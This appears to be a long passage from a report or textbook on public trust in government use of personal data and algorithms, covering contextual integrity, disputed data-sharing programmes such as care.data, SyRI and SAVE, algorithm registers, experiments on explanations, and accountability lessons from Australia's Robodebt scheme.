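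The date also matters because ChatGPT was only a few months old in February 2023, and just 15% of the workers were familiar with it. Republicans and Democrats also held similar views on government AI at the time. Margalit and Raviv warn that people may become less open to new information if AI becomes a partisan issue, as happened with climate change and vaccination.

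## How governments may use personal data, and what breaks confidence in them

People can also lose control when a government collects or shares their data, before anyone makes a decision about them. A tax return, a hospital visit and a bus journey can each leave a record, which an agency may be able to legally reuse even if the person it describes would object.

### Consent, legal basis and purpose

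Consent, a person's free and informed agreement to a use of their data, matters less in government than on shopping websites because people often can't refuse. A claimant who must tick a box to receive housing benefit hasn't freely agreed, and a tax office couldn't do its job if people could opt out of its records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), agencies therefore usually rely on another legal basis for using the data, such as a legal duty or a task in the public interest.

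A legal basis for one use of data doesn't cover every other use. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect data for a stated purpose and not later use them for an incompatible one. The GDPR generally treats research and statistics as compatible purposes, and a national law can authorise an incompatible use if it is necessary and proportionate.

Function creep is the use of data for purposes beyond the one it was collected for, often in small steps. Suppose a city installs cameras to charge drivers for entering the centre. The police later search the footage for stolen cars, and then the benefits agency checks it for claimants who say they are too ill to drive. Each step has a sensible reason, but residents might have opposed the cameras if they had known from the start that the footage would be used to check benefit claims.

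Predictive models add to the pressure on governments to reuse data, because the models learn from old records. A benefits agency that trains a fraud model on its own past claims is still using the data to check claims, which is close to the purpose it was collected for. If the agency adds records of school attendance and electricity use, it is much harder to argue that families gave that information for a similar purpose.

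### One health record, two uses

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way to judge whether a use of personal data violates privacy. On her view, privacy depends on whether data move according to the norms of the setting in which people gave them. It isn't the same as secrecy, since people tell their doctors things they hide from their employers. To apply this test, one asks whom the data describe, who sends and receives them, what kind of information they contain and on what terms they move.

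Suppose a patient tells a family doctor about a back injury, and two public bodies want the record.

| | Planning hospital beds | Investigating benefit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Person described | The patient | The patient, who also claims a disability benefit |
| Sender | The doctor's surgery | The doctor's surgery |
| Recipient | Health service planners | Fraud investigators |
| Information | Diagnosis, age and district | Diagnosis, name and address |
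| Terms | Confidential, and only for organising care | Without the patient's knowledge, to test the claim |

The patient did not consent to either use of the record. But bed planning fits the norms of health care fairly well, because it keeps the record within health care and serves the purpose people see doctors for. The fraud investigation takes the record out of health care and could cost the patient money. If patients expect this, some will tell their doctors less, and their treatment may suffer.

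Whether sharing personal data is acceptable can depend on the terms. If the claimant sends the agency a doctor's note and agrees that officials may check it, the surgery can confirm the same diagnosis to the same agency without breaking anyone's expectations. Bed planning could become objectionable if the planners gave named records to an insurance company.

Nissenbaum treats a broken norm as a reason for suspicion, which a strong enough benefit can outweigh. Otherwise the theory would forbid every new use of data. A taxpayer may think that catching fraud easily justifies reading a medical record, and a patient may disagree. The theory helps identify what has changed, but people still have to decide how much the change matters. A parliament could give investigators a legal basis for reading medical records without changing what patients expect of their doctors.

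### Four disputed programmes

| | What people were told | What the data were for | Who objected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data, England | A leaflet said that sharing records would improve care | Linking family doctors' records to hospital records for planning and research | Doctors, privacy campaigners and patients who opted out | NHS England paused it in 2014 and closed it in 2016 |
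| TraceTogether, Singapore | A minister said the data were only for contact tracing | Tracing COVID-19 contacts, but police could also demand the data | Users and privacy advocates | Parliament restricted police access in 2021, and the programme later closed |
| SyRI, Netherlands | The law was public, but the risk model was secret | Linking agencies' records to find possible benefit and tax fraud | Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers | A court ruled against it in 2020 |
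| Quayside, Toronto | Sensors would help run a new waterfront district | Managing energy, traffic and waste | Residents, academics and a privacy adviser to the project | The company withdrew in 2020 |

care.data had a legal basis, because a 2012 law let a national body collect records from family doctors without asking patients. In January 2014 the health service sent a leaflet to households across England. It didn't name the programme or include an opt-out form, and in a BBC poll fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that a society of actuaries had obtained hospital records covering 47 million patients for work on insurance. Those records came from an older scheme, but they gave patients a reason to doubt assurances about the new one. In *The social licence for research* (2015), Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods argue that legal authority wasn't enough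 because the programme disrupted what people expected of their family doctors. This is close to Nissenbaum's diagnosis.

The problem in Singapore was a 2020 promise by Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of TraceTogether, that its data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the criminal procedure code. Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of that code when he made the promise. The government then passed a law limiting police access to seven kinds of serious crime. By then, nearly four in five residents had the app or a token that did the same job, and the government planned to require one or the other for entry to many public places. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people still trusted the promise.

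The main problem with SyRI (System Risk Indication) was that outsiders couldn't check it. The state resisted disclosure because fraudsters might "game the system", as Kleizen and Van Dooren recall in *Is everything under control?*. That worry is reasonable, but the secrecy also kept honest people from finding out why the system had flagged them. The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI law breached the right to private life because it allowed agencies to link a great deal of data with too few safeguards and too little openness. The ruling didn't forbid linking data to find fraud, so a narrower system that outsiders could check might be lawful.

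In 2017, Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began planning a district in Toronto with a public agency. People objected before any of it was built. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser in 2018 after learning that other companies might not have to remove identifying details from data they collected there. Public opposition forced Sidewalk Labs to accept a smaller project. The company withdrew in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and blamed economic uncertainty. Nobody can tell whether the district would have gone ahead in a better economy.

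These programmes are well known because they caused disputes, so they can't show how often data sharing damages confidence. Belgian agencies, for example, routinely exchange personal data through national and regional platforms. The four cases do show that people can object for quite different reasons. A clearer leaflet might have helped care.data, but people would still have been unable to check SyRI's model.

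### A dispute over American voters' data

A recent American dispute concerns SAVE, a federal system for checking citizenship and immigration status. SAVE matches records, which doesn't require AI. Government agencies use it to check applicants for benefits and licences. States could already use it to check voters, but it drew mainly on immigration records, and users could look up only one person at a time.

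In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help states check voters' citizenship. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, to the main file of the Social Security Administration, the federal pensions agency. That file includes citizens by birth, whom SAVE had generally not covered. States could also now upload long lists of voters. The government created the Social Security number in the 1930s to record workers' earnings for benefits, so using it to check voters is a clear example of function creep.

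The United States has a version of purpose limitation. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, agencies may share a record without the person's consent only in limited circumstances. One is a "routine use", which must be "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". Congress passed the act after a public outcry over a 1960s proposal for a central government data bank. On 22 June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* that the new version of SAVE violated the act and the confidentiality rules for Social Security records. The agencies had launched it without the advance notice the act requires. Internal DHS documents from July and September 2025 had described the changes as "not in compliance" with the act and warned of inaccurate data.

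The inaccuracy comes from outdated Social Security records. An immigrant may get a Social Security number, become a citizen years later and never tell the Social Security Administration, because they don't have to until they need a new card or claim a benefit. Their file still lists them as a foreigner, and SAVE can return that status when a state uploads its voter list. In Texas, people flagged this way had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and had been a US citizen for more than a decade, temporarily lost his registration, according to the Associated Press report by Swenson and Hussein (2026), *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*.

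Nel's record may have been harmless in a pension file, but it became harmful when a state used it to decide who could vote. Members of the groups that sued said they had expected the pensions agency to keep their details confidential. Sooknanan compared the injury to a breach of confidence, in which someone reveals what another person told them in private. That reasoning is similar to contextual integrity, although the ruling is based on statutes.

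It is unclear how many citizens SAVE has wrongly flagged. The court record describes four in Texas. At least 25 states have used SAVE to check a total of 67 million registrations, so if it were wrong about one in 10,000, that would be 6,700 people.

The government argues that SAVE is useful and does limited harm. DHS said in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) that the system handled more than a million checks a day, most of which didn't concern the groups that sued, and called their fears about misuse and errors "amorphous". Several state election chiefs also found the new version more useful. SAVE doesn't cancel registrations itself, and the standard agreement tells states to contact anyone it doesn't confirm as a citizen, though this doesn't protect voters who never see the letter.

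The courts have not finally decided whether DHS's new system is lawful. EPIC, a privacy group and one of the plaintiffs, says that a Florida court ordered DHS to keep the features that Sooknanan had ruled unlawful. In September the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2026), refused to suspend Sooknanan's order and noted that the government had raised its central arguments only after losing. Three weeks later the Supreme Court, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), suspended the order until the appeals are over, with three justices dissenting. DHS can therefore use the new system in the meantime.

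Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government from waiting, as Knutson (2026) reports in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*. Knutson writes for Democracy Docket, whose founder, Marc Elias, represented Democratic Senate candidates in the case.

### Giving people control over their data

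If people dislike losing control of their data, giving some control back might raise their trust. Kleizen and Van Dooren tested this in a survey experiment with 402 adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Everyone read about an imagined system that would let public services more quickly request people's data from one another and from companies. The researchers also varied two things at random.

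| Group | Read about a planned project to let people decide who sees their data | Saw eight types of data as |
|---|---|---|
| Both (133 people) | Yes | An exercise |
| Information only (134) | Yes | A plain list |
| Exercise only (135) | No | An exercise |

In the exercise, people ticked who they would allow to see each type of data, including tax, welfare and police records. The options were different levels of government and private companies.

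The group that only read about control trusted and supported the system least. Kleizen and Van Dooren suggest that a bare list of sensitive records looked threatening, or that people didn't believe the promise. The two groups that did the exercise had similar levels of trust.

But the exercise gave participants no actual control. People who did only the exercise hadn't read a promise of control, yet they trusted the system about as much as people who got both the promise and the exercise, and they reported fewer concerns. Kleizen and Van Dooren warn that this may be "undue trust". An agency could perhaps get the same result with tick boxes that change nothing, which would raise trust without making the agency more trustworthy.

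People who had both the information and the exercise showed high trust but also the most concerns about data sharing. The researchers speculate that learning more made them more critical, while having a say reassured them about the government's intentions. In an exploratory analysis, people who already distrusted the federal government trusted the system more if they had both than if they had only one. The opposite was true for people with high trust in government.

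The effects were small. Group assignment explained about 3% of the variation in trust in the system, and adding people's backgrounds and existing attitudes raised this to 35%. Every group also received at least one of the two treatments, so the experiment can't show whether offering control works better than offering none. Real control would often be impractical. For example, a tax office can't let people hide their wages.

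### What the OECD's two data questions measure

In the OECD survey, more people expected agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes (52%) than to protect the data when using AI (32%). But the first question covers only what the agency itself would do with the data, while the second also covers what outsiders might do. Someone who thinks the tax office is honest but expects hackers to break in could answer yes to the first and no to the second, whether or not the office used AI.

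The two questions are also worded differently. The first is about how likely legitimate use would be if respondents shared their data with an agency, while the second is about how confident they are in what agencies could achieve with AI in the future. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of AI by asking everyone the same question about data protection but mentioning AI to only half of them.

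The share of people who expect their government to use personal data legitimately ranges from 34% in Colombia to 79% in Finland. In Japan, it rose from 30% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. People who expected legitimate use were confident in an average of only 0.25 more of the six outcomes for government AI than otherwise similar people who didn't. That is a third of the difference associated with expecting good regulation of new technology. Even if the whole 0.25 were due to how governments handle data, handling it better would remove only a small part of people's doubts about government AI.

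## Whether openness and explanations increase trust

One of the main complaints about SyRI was its secrecy. The usual remedy is transparency, which means making information about a system or decision available to people outside the agency. Governments often expect transparency to raise trust too. When Canada published a list of its federal AI systems, the minister in charge called it "an important step in building public trust", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

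### Four things called transparency

An agency can tell people that it uses AI. It can publish how a system works, including the code and the facts the model uses. It can let outsiders test the system, as Amsterdam did when it gave journalists access to Smart Check. Or it can explain a particular decision to the person affected. An agency can do one of these without doing the others. The Dutch state, for example, was open about the law behind SyRI but not about the risk model.

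One benefits agency might publish the code for its fraud model but suspend payments without giving reasons, while another with a similar model might keep its code secret but give every claimant a reason.

| | Code published, no reasons | Reasons given, code secret |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Can find out which facts the model considers, probably with expert help, but not why it flagged them | Can notice that the agency has the wrong income figure and send a payslip |
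| Journalist | Can spot a questionable variable, such as changes of address, and ask the agency to justify it | Can collect claimants' letters and look for patterns, but can't check that the reasons are the real ones |
| Auditor | Can run the code on invented cases, and can measure error rates if the agency also shares its data | Can compare the reasons with the case files, but can't test how the model treats other people |

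Claimants benefit more from being told the reasons for a decision than from seeing the system's code, which is more useful to journalists and auditors. Official auditors may be able to demand the code even if it isn't published, so publication probably matters most to journalists and academics.

Even a truthful reason can be unhelpful. Suppose the second agency uses logistic regression to score claims. For one claimant, the weighted total starts at −3.0. A recent change of address adds 0.7, and a gap between the income the claimant reported and the income the employer reported adds 1.6. The total is −0.7, so the score is

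$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.7}} \approx 0.33$$

and the agency suspends payments above 0.30. Without the change of address, the score would have been 0.20. Without the income gap, it would have been 0.09. The agency could therefore truthfully write that the claimant would still be getting paid if they hadn't moved. But they can't undo the move, whereas they might be able to show that the employer reported the wrong income. A good explanation has to include the facts that a person can check or correct.

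### The argument from openness to trust

Deepak Shukla of Amazon Web Services, which sells computing to governments, called transparency "the root to building trust" at an event covered by Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025). The idea is that when a government publishes information about its AI, people see and understand it, learn from it that the system is sound, and trust the system more.

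The argument can fail at any of these steps. It also holds only if the system is sound, since accurate information about a bad system should reduce trust.

### What governments publish

Several governments now keep public online registers of the algorithms they use. Britain launched its version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), in November 2021. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has a one-sheet summary for the general public and eight more sheets for specialists such as journalists and researchers. The entries in the UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* range from a mortgage repayment calculator to a model that assesses the fraud risk of advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit.

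Since 2024, UK central government has had to publish a record for any algorithmic tool, in pilot or full use, that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers software that summarises consultation replies, for example, but not a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. It also excludes most models that inform broad policy, such as forecasts of demand for a service. A model that shaped a national budget might therefore have no published record, although it could affect more people than any chatbot.

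Departments can withhold details that would endanger national security, reveal commercial secrets or help people game the tool. They usually just describe the tool more vaguely, and omit its record only if they can't admit that the tool exists. Gaming is a greater concern for some facts than for others. A fraudster who learns that a model checks for recent changes of address can delay reporting a move, but can't easily change what an employer tells the tax office.

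When DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, answered a freedom of information request in 2024, the rules didn't require police forces to publish records, and forces had published only two. Local councils don't have to publish records either.

The British register has grown quickly. It held 59 records in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 from 73 public bodies. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. This target excluded the departments' associated public bodies, and a tool that nobody identified would be missing without anyone noticing. The Government Digital Service's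 *Working in the open* therefore seems to go too far in calling the published records a "full picture" of central government services.

The Dutch Algorithm Register is much larger. Its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, about 40% more than in July 2025, and 513 participating organisations. A typical entry gives the algorithm's purpose, status, category and any impact assessment. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first.

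The number of entries depends heavily on how diligently each body reports. Asten, a small municipality, had published 13 descriptions, as many as the city of Tilburg, while Maastricht had joined the register and published none. The Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, said that in its first two years the register had listed only 2% of the estimated number of government algorithms that significantly affect people. That figure depends on a rough guess at the total, but the Dutch government acknowledged in a letter that parliament was also worried about slow progress. The government also said that the finance ministry planned to register the tax and customs services' algorithms in 2025 and the benefits office's in 2026, and that the ministry kept a separate category for exempt algorithms.

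Canada's AI register began in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 of its entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. The entries cover such things as each system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and expected results. About 44% of the systems were still in development, and 24% of the entries didn't specify what data the system used.

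These totals don't show which government uses the most AI. Canada lists many systems that Britain would leave out, since 86% of Canada's entries are for internal use. A Dutch entry can describe a simple decision tree that other countries might not count as AI.

### Whether anyone reads the registers

The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, says in its account of the research behind the British standard that members of the public may not actively look for information about algorithms. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, the research firm BritainThinks asked a diverse group of citizens what would make such information useful. They wanted it to be easy to understand and find, including for people without an internet connection. Claimants who don't know that an agency uses a fraud model have no reason to search for it, so an agency that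 wants them to know should probably mention the model in its decision letters.

A register could increase trust without everyone reading it, because a journalist can read it and tell others, much as a few academics checked Chicago's restaurant model for everybody else. Registers can also improve systems that no outsider examines. Think Digital Partners reports the argument that filling in a record makes departments set out exactly what a tool does. If an official discovers while doing this that nobody has measured the tool's errors, the department can fix the problem before anyone complains. The department would then deserve more trust, even if the public never heard about it.

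There is little evidence on whether registers affect trust. The Dutch dashboard counts participating organisations and published descriptions, not readers. The Government Digital Service says it analysed British records in March 2026 to evaluate how well they increase public understanding and trust, but its progress page gives no results. Analysing records can show whether they are clear, but measuring their effect on trust would take a survey experiment.

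Between January and March 2026, Canada asked the public how to improve its register, and it planned a second version by the end of the year. People who responded already knew the register existed, so their answers can't show how many other Canadians have heard of it.

### Whether people can judge a system from what they read

The entries in Canada's register make it hard to tell whether a system works well. Das and colleagues found that they contain little about errors, staff training or how officials should use their own judgement. One system checks the identity documents of people applying for a Social Insurance Number. According to its entry, it can do this "when certain criteria are met", which doesn't help a reader judge how often it rejects a genuine passport. Das and colleagues warn that registers like this may offer "visibility without contestability", because people can see that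 a system exists but can't use the entry to challenge it.

Some of these gaps may exist because the register is unfinished. The Government of Canada calls it an early version with only basic content, which it assembled from existing documents such as answers to parliamentary questions. But in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government promised to include how models were trained, how it measured success and what it did about bias. The fields that Das and colleagues list for the first version don't include any of these.

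More detail would help specialists, but they can still struggle to find a system's mistakes. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) describes an experiment on explainable AI, software designed to show how it reaches its results. Experienced participants missed some of the mistakes.

Claimants know their own circumstances better than experts do. Someone who has never heard of logistic regression can still see that an agency has counted their wages twice. This lets them correct their own case, but it doesn't show them whether the model treats other people fairly.

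### Experiments on explanations

Experiments can skip the first two steps of the argument by showing people the information directly. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) did this. Participants read about either a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. The descriptions varied in whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Officials normally have less discretion over visa applications than over suspected welfare fraud.

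Explanations increased trust more than access did. They also partly increased trust in the official who made the decision, not just in the algorithm. However, the effects differed between the visa and welfare scenarios, so an explanation that increases trust in decisions by one service may have little effect for another.

*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) later repeated the study in China and also found that explanations raised trust. But it found that access mattered too, and that transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". The finding about explanations now has support from two very different countries, but the finding about access is uncertain. A single replication can't show whether the difference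 comes from Chinese attitudes to government, the wording or chance.

Explanations seem to raise trust almost regardless of what they contain. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. They gave some of 717 participants an explanation of the procedure, others the reasons for the recommendation, and others both. All three explanations increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on how participants could get the result they wanted. An early summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), describes the effect of these instructions as "limited but real".

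Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may value the government's effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation contains. That is reasonable, but it is a problem for the case for building trust through openness. If almost any explanation works, people may trust the system more without having learned that it is sound. An agency could write friendly explanations for a bad model and gain about as much trust, just as the tick boxes in the Flemish data experiment raised trust without giving anyone control.

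*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026), a larger European study, found a similar result. It surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, including ones for public services, health and finance. Some people read a neutral description of a system, and others also read a non-technical explanation. The explanation made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the system, but privacy concerns persisted. Most of the increase seemed to come from more positive attitudes towards the systems, and less of it from changes in beliefs about them. This breakdown is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes or beliefs.

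People don't always need an explanation to trust an algorithm. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, studied advice on political forecasts and on whether offenders would commit another crime. People trusted algorithms quite a lot compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew almost nothing about the algorithms or had read that humans were just as good at the task. In a conjoint experiment, several features of algorithms that worry scholars made little difference to the public.

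This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on explanations. People may not care how an adviser works when they are choosing one, but still want to know why they have just lost a visa. A feature can also seem unimportant in a conjoint experiment because people notice a stronger one beside it. And a safeguard can be useful even if the public is indifferent to it. Lift inspections, for example, make people safer although few ask about them.

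### Promises of ethical AI

Agencies often publish general promises about their AI instead of explaining particular decisions. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested such promises in two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read that the federal government was using AI to find damaged roads, detect tax fraud and predict crowds at events. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security, and that it wasn't always clear why a program made a decision.

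Most groups then read one or more reassurances. In the first experiment, these included supervision of the projects by independent lawyers, a promise that decisions would always be fully explainable, and limits on the data the government would collect. In the second, people read that trained officials would evaluate the AI's results before any final decision, that staff would check each project for discrimination, or that a tamper-proof log would record every attempt to access the data.

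The reassurances had little effect. Those about fairness and data security may have helped slightly, but these results weren't robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers much better than the reassurances did. People more concerned about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to share data. Those who perceived more discrimination also trusted and supported the projects less. One respondent described losing benefits because a computer had swapped two dates.

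In interviews, officials were optimistic that careful design would earn trust. Campaign groups said much less about the safeguards in a particular project and relied on general ideas about government AI, often from past failures. If the public thinks like the campaign groups, agencies may get little credit for their safeguards in the short run.

But the experiments only tested the effect of promises. A careless government could promise fully explainable decisions as easily as a careful one, so readers had little reason to change their minds, and they may have been right not to by Onora O'Neill's standard of well-placed trust. Publishing the results of an independent test might have had more effect. The promises also covered three varied projects at once, whereas the visa refusal in Grimmelikhuijsen's study was a single decision.

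### When honest disclosure lowers trust

Openness can also reduce trust. The Living Library describes an experiment by René Kizilcec in which an algorithm adjusted the marks that students had received from their classmates. Students who read a paragraph about the process trusted the grading more. Those who also saw their raw marks and the exact adjustments trusted it no more than students who were told very little, and sometimes less. A benefits agency that showed people every adjustment might get the same reaction, though a course grade is different from a government decision.

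The content of a disclosure can also alarm people. In the UK experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, trust in government fell when people read that nobody knew how an AI reached its decisions. An agency that admitted this about its own system could expect a similar reaction. If transparency is meant to raise trust, the agency would seem to have a good reason to stay quiet.

Trust should arguably fall when a system is poor, because claimants who distrust a careless agency are more likely to check its letters and appeal. If transparency lowers trust in such a system, it has worked well, even though it would look like a failure in a poll.

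This reply is convincing for bad systems, but accurate figures can also make a good system look bad. The hypothetical agency with 100,000 claims would have to admit that three in four people it flagged did nothing wrong, which sounds terrible even though its model finds far more errors than the same number of random checks would.

The agency could prevent some of this misunderstanding by publishing the error rate of its previous method and what happens to people after they are flagged. Amsterdam's figures, for example, are easier to judge because the city also analysed its caseworkers' bias. A survey experiment could test whether the comparison helps by showing some people only the model's errors and others both the model's and the officials' errors.

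A careful agency still takes a risk by being the first to publish its error figures. People may read about its false positives and think better of a neighbouring agency that has never counted its own. Requiring every agency to publish the same figures would remove the other agency's advantage.

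## Who answers for a decision made with AI

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For example, the head of a benefits agency might have to explain to a parliamentary committee why a fraud model stopped hundreds of correct payments, answer its questions, and could lose the job as a result. An agency that has only published its error rates has not yet had to answer for them in this way.

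The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), because people were using the word for almost anything good about government. His definition requires an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman who can only make recommendations may still prompt parliament to act. If no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information.

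Transparency alone does not make a government accountable. A public register of algorithms can help a forum ask better questions, but a government can publish one that no forum ever examines. Responsibility also differs from accountability. It means having a task or having caused an outcome, and a programmer can be responsible for a fault that nobody asks about. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty, and a government can meet it by settling a lawsuit before any minister has to explain anything.

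### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

Suppose an agency wrongly stops someone's housing benefit on a fraud model's recommendation. The caseworker followed the recommendation, as the office expects. The caseworker's manager chose the model's threshold after reading the supplier's test results, and the supplier tested the model on records the agency provided. The minister approved a programme to reduce fraud but never saw the model. Each can truthfully point to somebody else, and none can explain the whole decision. The supplier knows how the model weighs the facts but not why the agency stops payments before phoning the claimant, while the caseworker knows the claimant's file but not how the model works.

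An agency can reduce this problem by naming one senior official to answer for the whole system, and by buying software only from suppliers that agree to explain it to auditors. The software can't take that official's place because it has no job or reputation to lose, even though it may be able to produce an explanation.

The public seems to agree that a person should answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, gave 978 people on a Chinese survey platform an invented case in which AI helped make a social welfare decision. The researchers varied who had to explain the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials operating it) and who could demand the explanation (political leaders, experts or citizens). Participants considered it more legitimate for humans to explain the decision than for the AI, and more legitimate for officials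 than for developers. They considered citizens the most legitimate people to receive the explanation, although the researchers had predicted that experts would rank above citizens because AI is so technical.

The participants were citizens themselves, which may have influenced their answer, and the experiment doesn't show that citizens could do the job well. A claimant can't inspect a fraud model, so an auditor who questions the agency in public might give people most of what they want. The preference for officials over developers also has a drawback, because the officials who operate a system are easy to find but often have the least power to change it.

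### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government failing to answer for automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the figures the tax office held from employers often covered a whole year. The Robodebt system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. If this average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated them as overpaid.

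Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses the job. In each of the other 13 fortnights, the worker earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and receives a benefit of A$600. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| In each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
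| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging creates a debt of A$5,200. Robodebt usually added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$5,720 for someone who owed nothing. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for only part of a year are unlikely to have such steady incomes.

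The scheme used only this arithmetic, with no machine learning, which makes it a more worrying precedent. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could have found the error, so nobody could claim the algorithm was too complex to understand, yet the scheme ran for four years.

### How the burden of proof moved

For years before Robodebt, the government compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

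Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt unless the recipient disproved it. From September 2016 the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year. Recipients might have to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for only six months, and some employers had since closed. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

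Many people never saw the letters, because the department sent them to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged in and confirmed that the annual figure was right, but weren't warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who went through the online system. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, which made the debts very hard to challenge.

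The department had a financial reason to shift the work to recipients. The wider budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Having officers phone each employer would have prevented most of the false debts, but it would also have used up much of the expected savings.

### Who knew, and which checks failed

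Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, raised the problem before the scheme began. Several bodies could then have stopped the scheme.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Government lawyers | In 2014 they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In 2017 an in-house lawyer advised that it was allowed as a last resort, citing no statute or case. |
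| Cabinet | In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a proposal that didn't mention averaging and wrongly said that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. |
| Ombudsman | In April 2017, after officials had misled his office, he reported that the debts were accurate on the available information. |
| Appeals tribunal | It cancelled some debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases and kept using the method. |
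| Outside law firm | In August 2018 its draft advice said that averaging was not permissible. The government never had the advice finalised. |
| Federal Court | In November 2019 it declared that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. |

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a document saying the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March the proposal for cabinet said it wouldn't. The royal commission didn't find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed so much in between.

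The tribunal came closest to working as an accountability forum. It heard the evidence, gave a judgement and could cancel a debt. But it did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal against them. An appeal might have led to a ruling that applied more widely. So a person could win on the ground that the method was invalid while the department used the same method on thousands of others.

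Staff who noticed the errors had even less influence. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's account of a benefits worker who went to a journalist in January 2017. The worker said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, dictated a response within 15 minutes that did not address the incorrect debts. The commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. Neither department responded to these deaths by reviewing the scheme as a whole.

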